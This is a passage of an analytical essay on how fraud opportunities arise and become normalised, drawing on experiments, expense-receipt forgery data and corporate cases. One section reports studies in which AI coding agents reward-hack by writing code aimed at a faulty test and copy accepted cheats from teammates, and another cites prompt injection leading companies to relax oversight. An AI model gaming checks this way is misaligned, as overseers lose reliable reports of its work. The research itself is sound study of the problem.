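Researchers in a laboratory know the true die roll, whereas nobody in a company knows how many frauds went unnoticed, so it's hard to say whether a change in software made fraud more common or just easier to see. Random assignment also means that the dial caused the extra cheating, rather than the kind of person who would choose to use one. The task has some connection to ordinary life, since Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour in it predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

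Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, from researchers who could easily afford it. They had no colleagues, no career to protect and no reason to fear a complaint from a supplier. They also cheated for themselves, while the manager in the invoice example cheats mainly for the company. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out social factors, such as the possibility of collusion.

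The human agents are a particular weakness because they were strangers recruited online who lost only a small bonus if they refused an instruction. A clerk who refuses could lose their job, so people in a company may obey dishonest instructions much more than 42% of the time, which may make the gap between people and machines smaller there. The finding that machines obey more often than people is therefore more believable than the size of the gap.

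The main studies also did not vary whether a person checked the reports. They can show that the way people instruct a machine affects how often they cheat, but they can't show whether that effect would remain if participants expected someone to compare the reports with the rolls. With such a check, the dial might have made hardly any difference.

### AI-made expense receipts

AI might also create opportunity by making forgery easier. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Faking Receipts with AI*, recalls that faking a receipt once required special paper and printers. Later it took some artistic skill to make a computerised receipt look real, and now AI can do the whole job. Fakes that expense platforms showed to the Financial Times had wrinkled paper, signatures and items that matched a real menu.

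The most detailed figures come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025, AppZen found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it flagged. By that autumn, their share was about 14%, according to *Expenses fraud* (ICAEW, 2025), from the English accountants' institute. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the share at 70.8% by mid-May 2026. Before AI, people mostly used templates from "sketchy web sites", according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026). *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that AI-made fakes overtook the templates in April 2026.

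These figures show a change in method, not necessarily an increase in fraud. A company could catch 100 template fakes one year, then 29 template fakes and 71 AI-made ones the next, with no rise in the total. AppZen may also have become better at recognising AI images. The sums are small as well. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, claiming $148,143 in total, or about $850 per company. Its co-founder said in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes were still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts".

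Another vendor's survey is much more alarming. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (June 2026) reported that 34% of the American and British professionals surveyed admitted making a fake business receipt with AI. Among Americans the figure was 40%, which PYMNTS breaks down into 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt. People in the last group may not have taken any money they weren't owed.

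The two sources are hard to reconcile. AppZen caught an average of about four employees per company. If a third of employees really forge receipts, AppZen must be missing nearly all of them. Otherwise, the survey greatly overstates the problem. Both companies sell protection against fake receipts, so neither has much reason to play down the danger.

The details of the frauds support the institutional view more than the headlines do. AI-made fakes averaged about $100, compared with $182 for template fakes, and AppZen's co-founder believes that people deliberately keep the AI-made ones below companies' automatic approval limits. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. A company that approves every claim under $75 without checking it has chosen that policy, and would pay a crude fake as readily as a convincing one.

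A company can also compare the receipt with its card records. If an employee claims $90 for a client dinner, the records should show a $90 payment to a restaurant that evening. A fake dinner has no such payment, however realistic the receipt looks. PYMNTS presents this as the one defence that still works, though it doesn't help with cash claims. OpenAI told Fox Business, in *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, that its images carry metadata marking them as AI-made, but an employee could avoid this by photographing a printout.

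But suppose a company's finance team inspected every receipt by eye in 2023 and caught most of the fakes. In 2026 the team is just as diligent but catches few of them. An executive at SAP Concur, another expense platform, says it now tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes." The company in this example has become easier to defraud without any change in its organisation. The new opportunity came from the technology, even though the remedy, matching claims to card records, is organisational.

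Step 3 conflates these two things. Zweers and colleagues are largely right that companies can close such gaps through governance. But that doesn't mean poor governance created them, and a company that believes it did may not think to recheck its controls when the technology improves.

### The capable individual

The third rival view is that people, not organisations or technology, commit fraud, and that an opportunity matters little without someone who can use it. Wolfe and Hermanson added capability to the fraud triangle for this reason. Carcello and Hermanson (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, describe capability as including knowledge, skill, position and the ability to handle stress. On their account, someone with a motive, an opportunity and an excuse can still not commit fraud because they lack capability. Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson, in *The Effect of Alternative Fraud Model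 Use on Auditors’ Fraud Risk Judgments*, add intelligence and ego to the list.

The ACFE's data are consistent with this. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for other employees, and people with over ten years at the organisation took four times as much as those in their first year (ACFE, 2026). Senior and long-serving people know more about how the organisation works, but they can also approve larger payments and override more controls, so the figures could also be evidence for opportunity. Position is awkward for the theory in general, because the organisation decides who holds each position.

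Most of the prisoners Cressey interviewed did not think their thefts had taken unusual ability, though many were good at getting on with the people who checked their work, and that may be an unusual ability in itself.

AI seems to reduce the need for skill in particular. Forging a receipt once took an eye for fonts, but now a one-sentence prompt is enough. The manager in the invoice example needs no technical knowledge, only enough authority to get a setting changed. The capability that fraud still requires is mainly position and nerve, and the dial experiments suggest that people need less nerve when they don't have to state the lie.

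Focusing on individuals is also difficult in practice. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports the ACFE's finding that 88% of fraudsters had passed their pre-employment checks without raising a red flag. A company presumably wants to hire capable people, but it would struggle to screen out the dishonest ones. It is easier to restrict what any one person can change, however capable they are.

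Researchers have made little progress in testing these models against each other. Boyle and colleagues (2015) noted that nobody had empirically tested the fraud triangle against the models meant to improve on it. They examined how the choice of model affects auditors' judgements of risk. Their study can show which model makes auditors more suspicious, but not which one is right about where fraud comes from.

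### Evidence that would separate the views

The most informative test would put one AI system under different controls. Suppose a company has 40 branches that all use the same invoice software. It picks 20 at random and gives each a validator who can read the contracts and question any change. Auditors then secretly plant false categories in every branch, make sure suppliers are still paid correctly, and record how long it takes someone to report the problem.

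The auditors would plant the errors by changing a setting in some branches and retraining the software on bad examples in others. If validators cut the typical time to discovery from a year to a month for both kinds of error, opacity adds little opportunity once somebody is checking. If they find the changed settings in a month but take 11 months to find the retrained software, Zweers and colleagues are right to treat opacity as a separate factor. It would be worth repeating the test with loan ratings, where a validator can't look up the answer.

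To test whether AI creates opportunity for fraud, the company would leave some branches without validators, with clerks sorting the invoices in half of them and software in the other half. A manager working with the auditors would then give the clerks and the software the same dishonest instruction. If most clerks carry it out without telling anyone, replacing them with software removes much less protection than the die-roll results suggest. This would test obedience better than the laboratory did because the clerks would have real jobs to lose, but that would also make it harder to justify ethically.

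Capability is difficult to test this way, since researchers cannot assign employees the ability to commit fraud. They could instead track managers who move between branches with the same software and controls. The individual matters a great deal if suspicious categories appear at each branch a manager moves to, and less if they continue at the old branch under the next manager.

Expense platforms may already have the data for a cheaper study. Their customers probably began matching receipts to card records at different times, while employees everywhere had access to much the same image generators. Researchers could compare how much each company paid out on fake receipts before and after it started matching. They would have to audit a random sample of old claims, because companies usually catch more fakes once they start looking properly, so a count of detected fraud would make matching look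 less effective than not matching.

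## How a tolerated misuse becomes routine

A practice that breaks an organisation's rules is normalised when people there come to treat it as ordinary. For that to happen, somebody has to see the practice, or at least its effects, and stop minding. The false categories in the invoice example could go on for years because nobody finds out about them, but that fraud would not be normalised.

In step 4 of their argument, Zweers and colleagues suggest that when oversight is weak, people can come to accept a fraud that persists. They don't explain how, but sociologists and management researchers have studied the question for decades.

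### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber seals badly. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

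Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) attributes the launch to what it calls the normalisation of deviance, rather than to managers breaking safety rules under pressure to keep to a schedule. Vaughan, a sociologist who had already written a book about a drugstore chain's fraud against Medicaid, at first expected to find misconduct at NASA too.

The original design did not allow for any gas damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They ran tests and calculated how much erosion a ring could survive. The damage was well within that limit, and a second ring sat behind the first, so they judged the risk acceptable and recorded this through the official procedure.

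The next time a ring came back eroded, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed none. When the damage was worse than before, they analysed it again and accepted a little more. Some flights came back with no damage, which made it harder to see a trend. McLoughlin (2026), in *Living Above The Algorithm*, describes the process as a cultural drift in which people reclassify repeated anomalies as "familiar and acceptable".

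The same thing could happen to a careful company that checks its invoice software. Suppose the validator's instructions allow 1% of categories to be wrong. The first review finds 1.8%, and everyone agrees that this is tolerable for a new system. The next review finds 2.5%, which is not much more than last time. If the company accepts an increase of 0.7 percentage points at each review, it will be tolerating an error rate of more than 7% by the ninth, though nobody would have agreed to that at the start.

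Vaughan also found that the way NASA and its contractors divided their work hid the pattern, and called this structural secrecy. The people who worked on the joint knew the details, but managers further up received shorter summaries, in which years of argument about erosion became a statement that the risk was acceptable. Nobody had to conceal anything. In the invoice company, the validator might report that errors are "within tolerance" to a finance director who might not know that the tolerance has changed eight times.

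On Vaughan's account, the engineers believed the joint was safe enough, followed NASA's procedure for accepting a risk and wrote their reasons down where others could read them. They were not trying to deceive anyone, so none of this was fraud.

This account explains the night before the launch less well, because some engineers clearly thought that launching was dangerous. Vaughan argues that both sides still followed NASA's customary rules for technical arguments. Under those rules, the engineers had to support their case with numbers, and they had few that linked cold to O-ring damage. Someone who finds this argument too generous to the managers can still accept Vaughan's explanation of the previous five years.

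### Trusting AI because it worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is mainly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Companies know that language models are unreliable, but let them take actions with real consequences anyway. This usually goes well, and companies gradually reduce or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they mistake the lack of a successful attack for proof of good security.

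The essay is a warning by an experienced observer and doesn't measure how often companies do this. But a good record can mislead. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has the wrong category, and a reviewer checks 40 a day for 20 working days, or 800 invoices. The chance of finding no errors is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. A company that cancels the checks after a perfect month could still have a system that makes a mistake every day.

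Rehberger's companies also differ from Thiokol in that Thiokol's engineers examined the rings after flights and could get used to the damage they saw, whereas a company that stops checking no longer sees its errors. Vaughan's account therefore describes organisations where somebody checks but the standard slips. It gives little support to the idea that misuse becomes normal where nobody has the job of checking, which is the situation Zweers and colleagues describe.

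### Corruption that people know about

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) deals with people who know, or once knew, that a practice is wrong. It combines three processes to explain how employees who are respectable in the rest of their lives can take part in corruption at work for years.

The first way misuse becomes routine is institutionalisation, in which a corrupt act becomes part of the organisation's ordinary procedures. A manager might underpay one plumber to get through a bad month. If that works, the manager does it again, then writes it into the instructions for the accounts team. After a while, staff underpay plumbers because that is the standard procedure.

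Employees also develop shared excuses, which Ashforth and Anand call rationalisation. They may deny responsibility ("head office sets the targets"), deny that anyone is hurt ("it's a few pounds per invoice") or deny that the victim deserves better ("plumbers pad their bills anyway"). A newcomer to a corrupt department can learn these excuses from colleagues, whereas Cressey's embezzlers each had to find their own.

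The third process, socialisation, is how newcomers learn to take part. The organisation might reward them for going along, start them on small favours, or put them in a dilemma where a corrupt act looks like the least bad option. A new clerk could begin by processing a few doubtful invoices as routine and only later come across the burst pipes. By then, the clerk would have to admit to months of processing doubtful invoices in order to object.

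The processes reinforce one another. Once a practice is routine, people have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. The excuses give newcomers a reason to join in, and those who do then need the excuses themselves. Zweers and colleagues discuss routines and shared excuses but not how an organisation brings in new people, which matters if a fraud is to outlast those who started it.

Ashforth and Anand offered a theory based on earlier research and known scandals. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) quote Ashforth and Anand's claim that employees may become "unable to see the inappropriateness of their behaviors", but point out that work of this kind "does not provide empirical evidence" that such processes exist.

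### Telling the two apart

The difference between the accounts is mainly in what people believe about the practice.

| | Vaughan | Ashforth and Anand |
|---|---|---|
| What people believe | The practice is within the rules | The practice breaks the rules but is excusable |
| How it starts | An unexpected anomaly | A deliberate corrupt act |
| Why it lasts | Each accepted anomaly becomes the new baseline | Routine, shared excuses and the training of newcomers |
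| Example | A validator slowly accepts more wrong categories | Staff know that urgent repairs are underpaid |
| Could it be fraud? | Not while people honestly believe it is within the rules | Yes, if it deceives someone |

A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would describe the practice to the person it affects. A Thiokol engineer could have explained the erosion limits to an astronaut without exposing a lie, though the astronaut might have been alarmed. A manager who underpays plumbers will not want to explain the setting to a plumber. Ashforth and Anand's account also better fits the auditors who shared test answers at large firms, since they presumably knew they were cheating.

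A practice can move from one column of the table to the other. In the medical billing example, reviewers who in good faith accept a slightly higher rate of severe diagnoses each quarter are going through Vaughan's process. A head of billing who then learns that many of the diagnoses are false can continue only by finding an excuse.

McLoughlin makes a related distinction between routines and norms, because people can repeat something every day without thinking it legitimate. A company where everybody reluctantly processes the false invoices has a routine. It has also normalised the fraud if nobody there still thinks of it as an offence, but payment records can't show what people think. McLoughlin reviewed 46 papers on AI, ethics and normalisation, and their most common keywords were surveillance, bias and learning. Researchers seem to have paid much less attention to how employees get used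 to an AI system that cheats.

### Experiments on gradual dishonesty

Both accounts assume that people accept in small steps what they would refuse all at once. Gino and Bazerman tested this by having participants judge someone else's estimates. In the first of their four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more. But the computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside the 10% limit. Gino and Bazerman designed these payments to mimic the incentives of an auditor who is paid by the client.

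The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before they jumped to about $14. The other group's estimates rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level, passing the 10% limit in round 4. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. A second study, with 74 people, found a similar gap of 43% to 12%.

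This would be some of the best evidence for step 4 if the results had held up, because the participants watched misconduct, as a colleague or an auditor might, rather than committing it alone. Bazerman wrote on the website Many Co-Authors in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, The Atlantic reports. Gino denies any wrongdoing.

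Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied cheaters rather than observers. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A hidden code let the researchers match each answer sheet to its worksheet and see who had taken too much.

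One group earned 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the last, and the remaining group earned $2.50 throughout. The group whose pay rose gradually cheated at about double the rate of the others. According to the researchers, quoted by Big Think, 50% of that group cheated in the first round. In the last round 60% did, compared with about 30% of the group whose pay jumped.

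The group on steady pay had as many chances to cheat as the gradual group but cheated less, which suggests that practice alone doesn't make people dishonest. Starting with small sums also seems to matter, probably because a small theft is easier to excuse. But each group had only about 24 students, so the difference between 60% and 30% is about seven people.

### When cheating becomes automatic

The students in that experiment had three rounds in which to cheat. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) looked at what happens over 100 rounds. Participants saw a box of dots for a second and reported which side had more. They earned 5 cents for choosing one side and half a cent for choosing the other, whichever was correct. In a pilot with 36 students, 19 (53%) eventually began choosing the better-paid side every time and did so until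 the end. Their answers then took about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7, and Reeck and Ariely infer that these students had stopped considering the right answer.

The share varied widely between experiments, and fell to 19% in the next one, which had 78 students. The definition is also somewhat arbitrary. People counted as continuous cheats if they never answered honestly against their own interest in the last 10% of the trials that tempted them to lie, and someone who was just bored might do the same.

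The third experiment, with 79 people, compared two displays. Half the participants saw their total earnings after each trial, and 45% of them became continuous cheats. The other half saw how many times they had chosen each side, and only 10% of them became continuous cheats. A company could cheaply copy the second display by showing managers how many repairs the software has classified as urgent and how many as routine, next to the amount it has saved.

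Participants in this experiment who cheated continuously also rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. When the researchers described continuous cheating, the two groups judged it about equally harshly. So people can cheat continuously and still know it's wrong. This supports the idea that misconduct can become routine, but not the stronger idea that people then stop seeing it as misconduct.

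Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed data from earlier studies by other teams and found that gradual change made continuous cheating more likely, partly because people made more excuses. The reanalysis helps to explain the older results, but it doesn't replicate them with new data.

### A bribe taken in one step

Experiments on bribery, by contrast, suggest that serious misconduct does not always develop gradually. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four studies led by Nils Köbis, who later led the die-roll experiments on delegating to AI. The first was a five-round auction game, as Pacific Standard describes in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. Severe bribery was more common among participants who could offer a severe bribe straight away than among those who had first engaged in minor corruption. The payoffs were the same size in both conditions, and differences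 in how people judged the acts did not explain the result.

Köbis, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, suggests that when decisions follow quickly on one another, people may prefer to act corruptly once and collect the benefit rather than do so repeatedly. Paying an official one large bribe instead of three separate ones means feeling guilty only once.

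The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. In the maths experiment, each round brought its own reward, so a student could cheat a little and stop there. In the bribery studies, people could reach the big prize with one act or several, and many seem to have preferred one. People may well start gradually when the misconduct has to be repeated anyway, such as padding an expense claim every month, but commit misconduct that needs only one decision without building up to it. None of these experiments compares the two situations directly.

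All of these studies lasted about an hour and involved people who would never see each other again. They can show how a person's willingness to cheat changes from one round to the next, but step 4 is about a group over years. The only one of these studies in which people judged someone else's misconduct failed to replicate.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), of Harvard Business School, studied a group of AI agents. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Vaid filed the predictions and planned analysis before each experiment began, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

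Each agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer wherever the test expected it, which is a form of reward hacking.

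When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. The agents had a rule against cheating in both cases, but those given the sentence also knew what the check would let through.

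Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To test whether seeing cheats caused the cheating, Vaid also planted cheats in the record and varied their number. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
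| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat caused most of the harm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when Vaid gave networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

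### Why rejecting the cheat helped little

Rejecting cheats reduced copying, but many agents still cheated, although Vaid had expected them to copy a cheat because it had been accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. After seeing those cheats in the record, 34% of agents still cheated.

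Two explanations are probably both partly right. The first is permission, since an accepted cheat shows what the group allows. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their choice, but written reasoning can leave out the real cause, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 matched working alone and 1 matched being told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. Much of the apparent permission therefore came from simply seeing the cheat.

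The second explanation is that the shared file showed agents how to cheat. Honest code always failed the faulty test, and the cheat was the only example of code that passed. Other agents could see that the cheat had been rejected as wrong, but they could still read it in the file. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would work better.

Some agents cheated after seeing honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no examples of cheating. When the record showed six such failures, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

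Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning in the team's chat, compared with 82% when the check had already accepted the cheat. The warning's location also mattered, since a note in the record next to an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The gap was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

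About 80% of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Other models and settings can give different results. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. The test was informal and run by one person, but it fits Vaid's result for Claude and suggests that an agent can avoid cheating and still leave a colleague's cheat in place.

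Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the theorem trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

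Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments, because the agents that see a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that shared exploits on a message board were unlikely to have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because agents were exposed to them at random.

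### What carries over to people

Vaid based the main prediction on research findings that people follow what others in their group do and are more likely to break a rule after seeing signs that others have broken it. The agents behaved much as predicted. But language models learn from human writing and readily imitate any example in front of them, so their behaviour could have a different cause.

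The agents also lacked most of what makes fraud difficult for people. They could not lose a job or go to prison, and they had no friends among the people they cheated. The cheat was in a file that everyone could open, whereas a manager who commits fraud usually tries to keep it out of shared files. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of how many clerks would copy a colleague.

The finding about automatic acceptance seems more likely to carry over. At the invoice company, a new clerk who wonders whether a burst pipe can be routine might look up earlier cases. The clerk finds 300 burst pipes, all classified as routine, marked "approved" and paid. Nobody decided that those categories were right, because the software assigned them and the payment system approved whatever matched. But the clerk would reasonably take the list for company policy.

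If the acceptance label has a similar effect on people, a company should be careful about what it marks as approved. "Paid as classified" would be a more accurate label for an invoice that nobody compared with the contract. For agents, Vaid similarly recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

The finding about rejection applies less clearly to people. They can learn a method from a detected fraud, much as Cressey's accountant learned one from courses on detecting embezzlement. But employees who hear about a detected fraud usually also hear that the culprit lost a job, whereas the penalty in Vaid's audit experiment was a few words in a file. People also have more ways of earning approval than passing a single faulty test, though a department that can't meet its cost target honestly is uncomfortably close to Vaid's set-up.

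### What changes when a setting repeats the misconduct

None of these experiments tests whether people get used to misconduct differently when software carries it out, so any answer is an inference.

Suppose clerks at the invoice company classify repairs by hand, and the fraud can continue only if each new clerk goes along with it. Over several years, 12 new clerks arrive. If each has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting the practice, the chance that the fraud survives all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If the department has normalised the fraud, so that older clerks explain it away and the chance of refusal falls to 5%, the chance of survival nearly doubles to 0.95¹², or about 54%.

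With software, the company doesn't ask any of the 12 to classify anything. A new clerk may still notice the burst pipes and complain, but the fraud doesn't depend on the clerk's agreement. Automation almost completely supplies the first of Ashforth and Anand's three processes, since a setting is already a routine. It makes the other two less necessary, because employees don't need shared excuses if nobody knows there is anything to excuse, and newcomers don't need training in a practice that the software carries out.

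This weakens step 4 but also makes the problem worse, because an automated fraud can last for years without becoming normal to anyone. Investigators therefore shouldn't infer a corrupt culture from a long fraud, and even a company with an honest culture may be at risk.

The manager who orders the setting also avoids most of the gradual slide into dishonesty. In the dots experiment, people became careless by lying repeatedly. The manager lies once and then receives the savings, which is closer to the single large bribe that Köbis's participants preferred. If Köbis is right that people dislike repeating a corrupt act, a setting that repeats it for them removes an obstacle to fraud.

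Automation can also help to end a fraud. When 12 clerks have each falsified invoices, all 12 have a reason to keep quiet. A fraud carried out through a software setting may implicate only the manager responsible for it. That manager's replacement has nothing to confess and can quickly change the setting back, but has to check it first and would probably face an awkward conversation about why repair costs are about to rise.

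That conversation illustrates the part of Vaughan's account that probably applies best to software. After a year, the lower repair bill becomes the basis for next year's budget. Paying the urgent rate now looks like overspending, even to someone who has never heard of the setting. If the company later retrains the software on its own past invoices, the false categories become the examples of correct ones. Nobody has to defend the original decision, because it is no longer visible as a decision. Vaid regards a similar question about AI agents as an open problem, namely whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set causes lasting misbehaviour.

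A company could interrupt this by making important settings expire. Someone would then have to renew the repair setting every year and give the reason again, after checking the original contract as well as last year's figures. Reeck and Ariely tried something similar. After a round of the dots task, they let participants choose between keeping the unequal pay and switching to equal pay, which removed the temptation to lie but earned them less. Among those who had been fairly honest, 68% switched. Five of the 15 continuous cheats also switched, and their answers became far less biased. A forced decision may therefore help some people to stop, but it probably shouldn't be left to the manager who chose the setting.

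## Three cases compared

The invoice company is invented, so it has exactly the gaps that the argument needs, whereas real organisations are messier. There are detailed public records of misconduct or alleged misconduct at an American health insurer, a medical software company and an audit network. The three cases can be compared by what the system did, who had to check it, whether anyone had to give reasons, how long the practice lasted, whether it became routine, and who exposed it.

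In each case, a system kept producing or recording something that somebody should have questioned, so the argument of Zweers and colleagues ought to apply, even though none of the cases involved an AI system cheating unobserved. The insurer's computers suggested diagnoses that doctors themselves then added, the software company's alert followed a simple rule, and the auditors mostly cheated by email.

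### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is a large American healthcare group that insures patients and treats them. In January 2026 five of its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations covering 2009 to 2018. The US Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* gives the government's account. No court determined whether Kaiser was liable, and Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing.

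The allegations concern Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and more for sicker members. It judges how sick they are from diagnosis codes the insurer submits. A diagnosis counts only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For outpatients, the diagnosis must also have required or affected care at that visit.

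According to the US Department of Justice, Kaiser mined patients' medical histories for diagnoses that it had not yet submitted. Headings in the department's complaint mention data mining, chart review, and programmes called "refresh" and "missed-opportunities". Kaiser then allegedly sent doctors "queries" urging them to add the diagnoses to the record of an earlier visit. Doctors did so in an addendum, a late note attached to the record, often months and sometimes more than a year after the visit.

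Suppose a woman sees her doctor in March about a sprained wrist. In October a program finds an old mention of kidney disease in her file, and the doctor receives a query asking for an addendum to the March visit. The diagnosis is false if she doesn't have kidney disease, and even if she does, it doesn't count because it had nothing to do with the visit. The complaint included both kinds of diagnosis, and the court allowed both theories to go forward, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026).

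Late addenda make validation harder. A reviewer who compares the code with the patient's record will find they match, because the addendum has changed the record. The internal auditor in the invoice example had the same problem. To find the error, the reviewer has to notice the date of the addendum and ask what the doctor dealt with on the day of the visit.

The government alleged that audits by Kaiser's own compliance office had identified inappropriate addenda, that some of its doctors had warned that these were false claims, and that Kaiser ignored both. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the government also accused Kaiser of failing to remove diagnoses that Kaiser later found to lack clinical support.

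Kaiser allegedly pressured doctors by setting targets for individuals and whole facilities, singling out those that fell short, and telling them that each missing diagnosis cost Kaiser, the facility and the doctors themselves money. It also allegedly tied bonuses to the targets. Doctors deciding whether to refuse a query were therefore supposed to act as a check on a practice that affected their own pay.

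According to these allegations, Kaiser had people with the duty and ability to check, but it had neither a compliance office with the authority to stop the queries nor managers willing to act on what the office found. Medicare's rules also imposed a kind of justification requirement, since diagnoses had to be supported in the visit record. But the people who wanted the extra diagnoses also asked for the notes that would support them, so the justification was written after the decision had been made.

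The complaint alleged that Kaiser added roughly half a million diagnoses, which brought in about $1 billion in improper payments, as reported in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement*. That is about $2,000 per diagnosis. The $556 million settlement is a little over half the alleged gain and far below the triple damages Kaiser risked in court.

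Employees exposed the practice. Ronda Osinek, who trained Kaiser's doctors in the coding rules, sued in August 2013, and the physician James Taylor sued in October 2014. Six whistleblowers filed cases in all. The government joined the litigation in July 2021. If the government's dates are right, the practice continued for about five years after Osinek described it to a court.

Kaiser replied that the cases "involved a dispute about how to interpret" Medicare's requirements, and that it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a long lawsuit. This is a serious defence if Kaiser honestly believed its interpretation at the time. The alleged warnings make the defence harder to accept but don't refute it.

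Targets for each facility and named programmes suggest that the practice was a well-established procedure. But doctors complained, compliance staff reported problems and six people went to court, so many employees never came to see it as ordinary.

### Practice Fusion

The facts in the next case are firmer because the company admitted them. Practice Fusion supplied free electronic record software to tens of thousands of American healthcare providers and earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared on doctors' screens during appointments. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million over a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for. The court papers call the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X", but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

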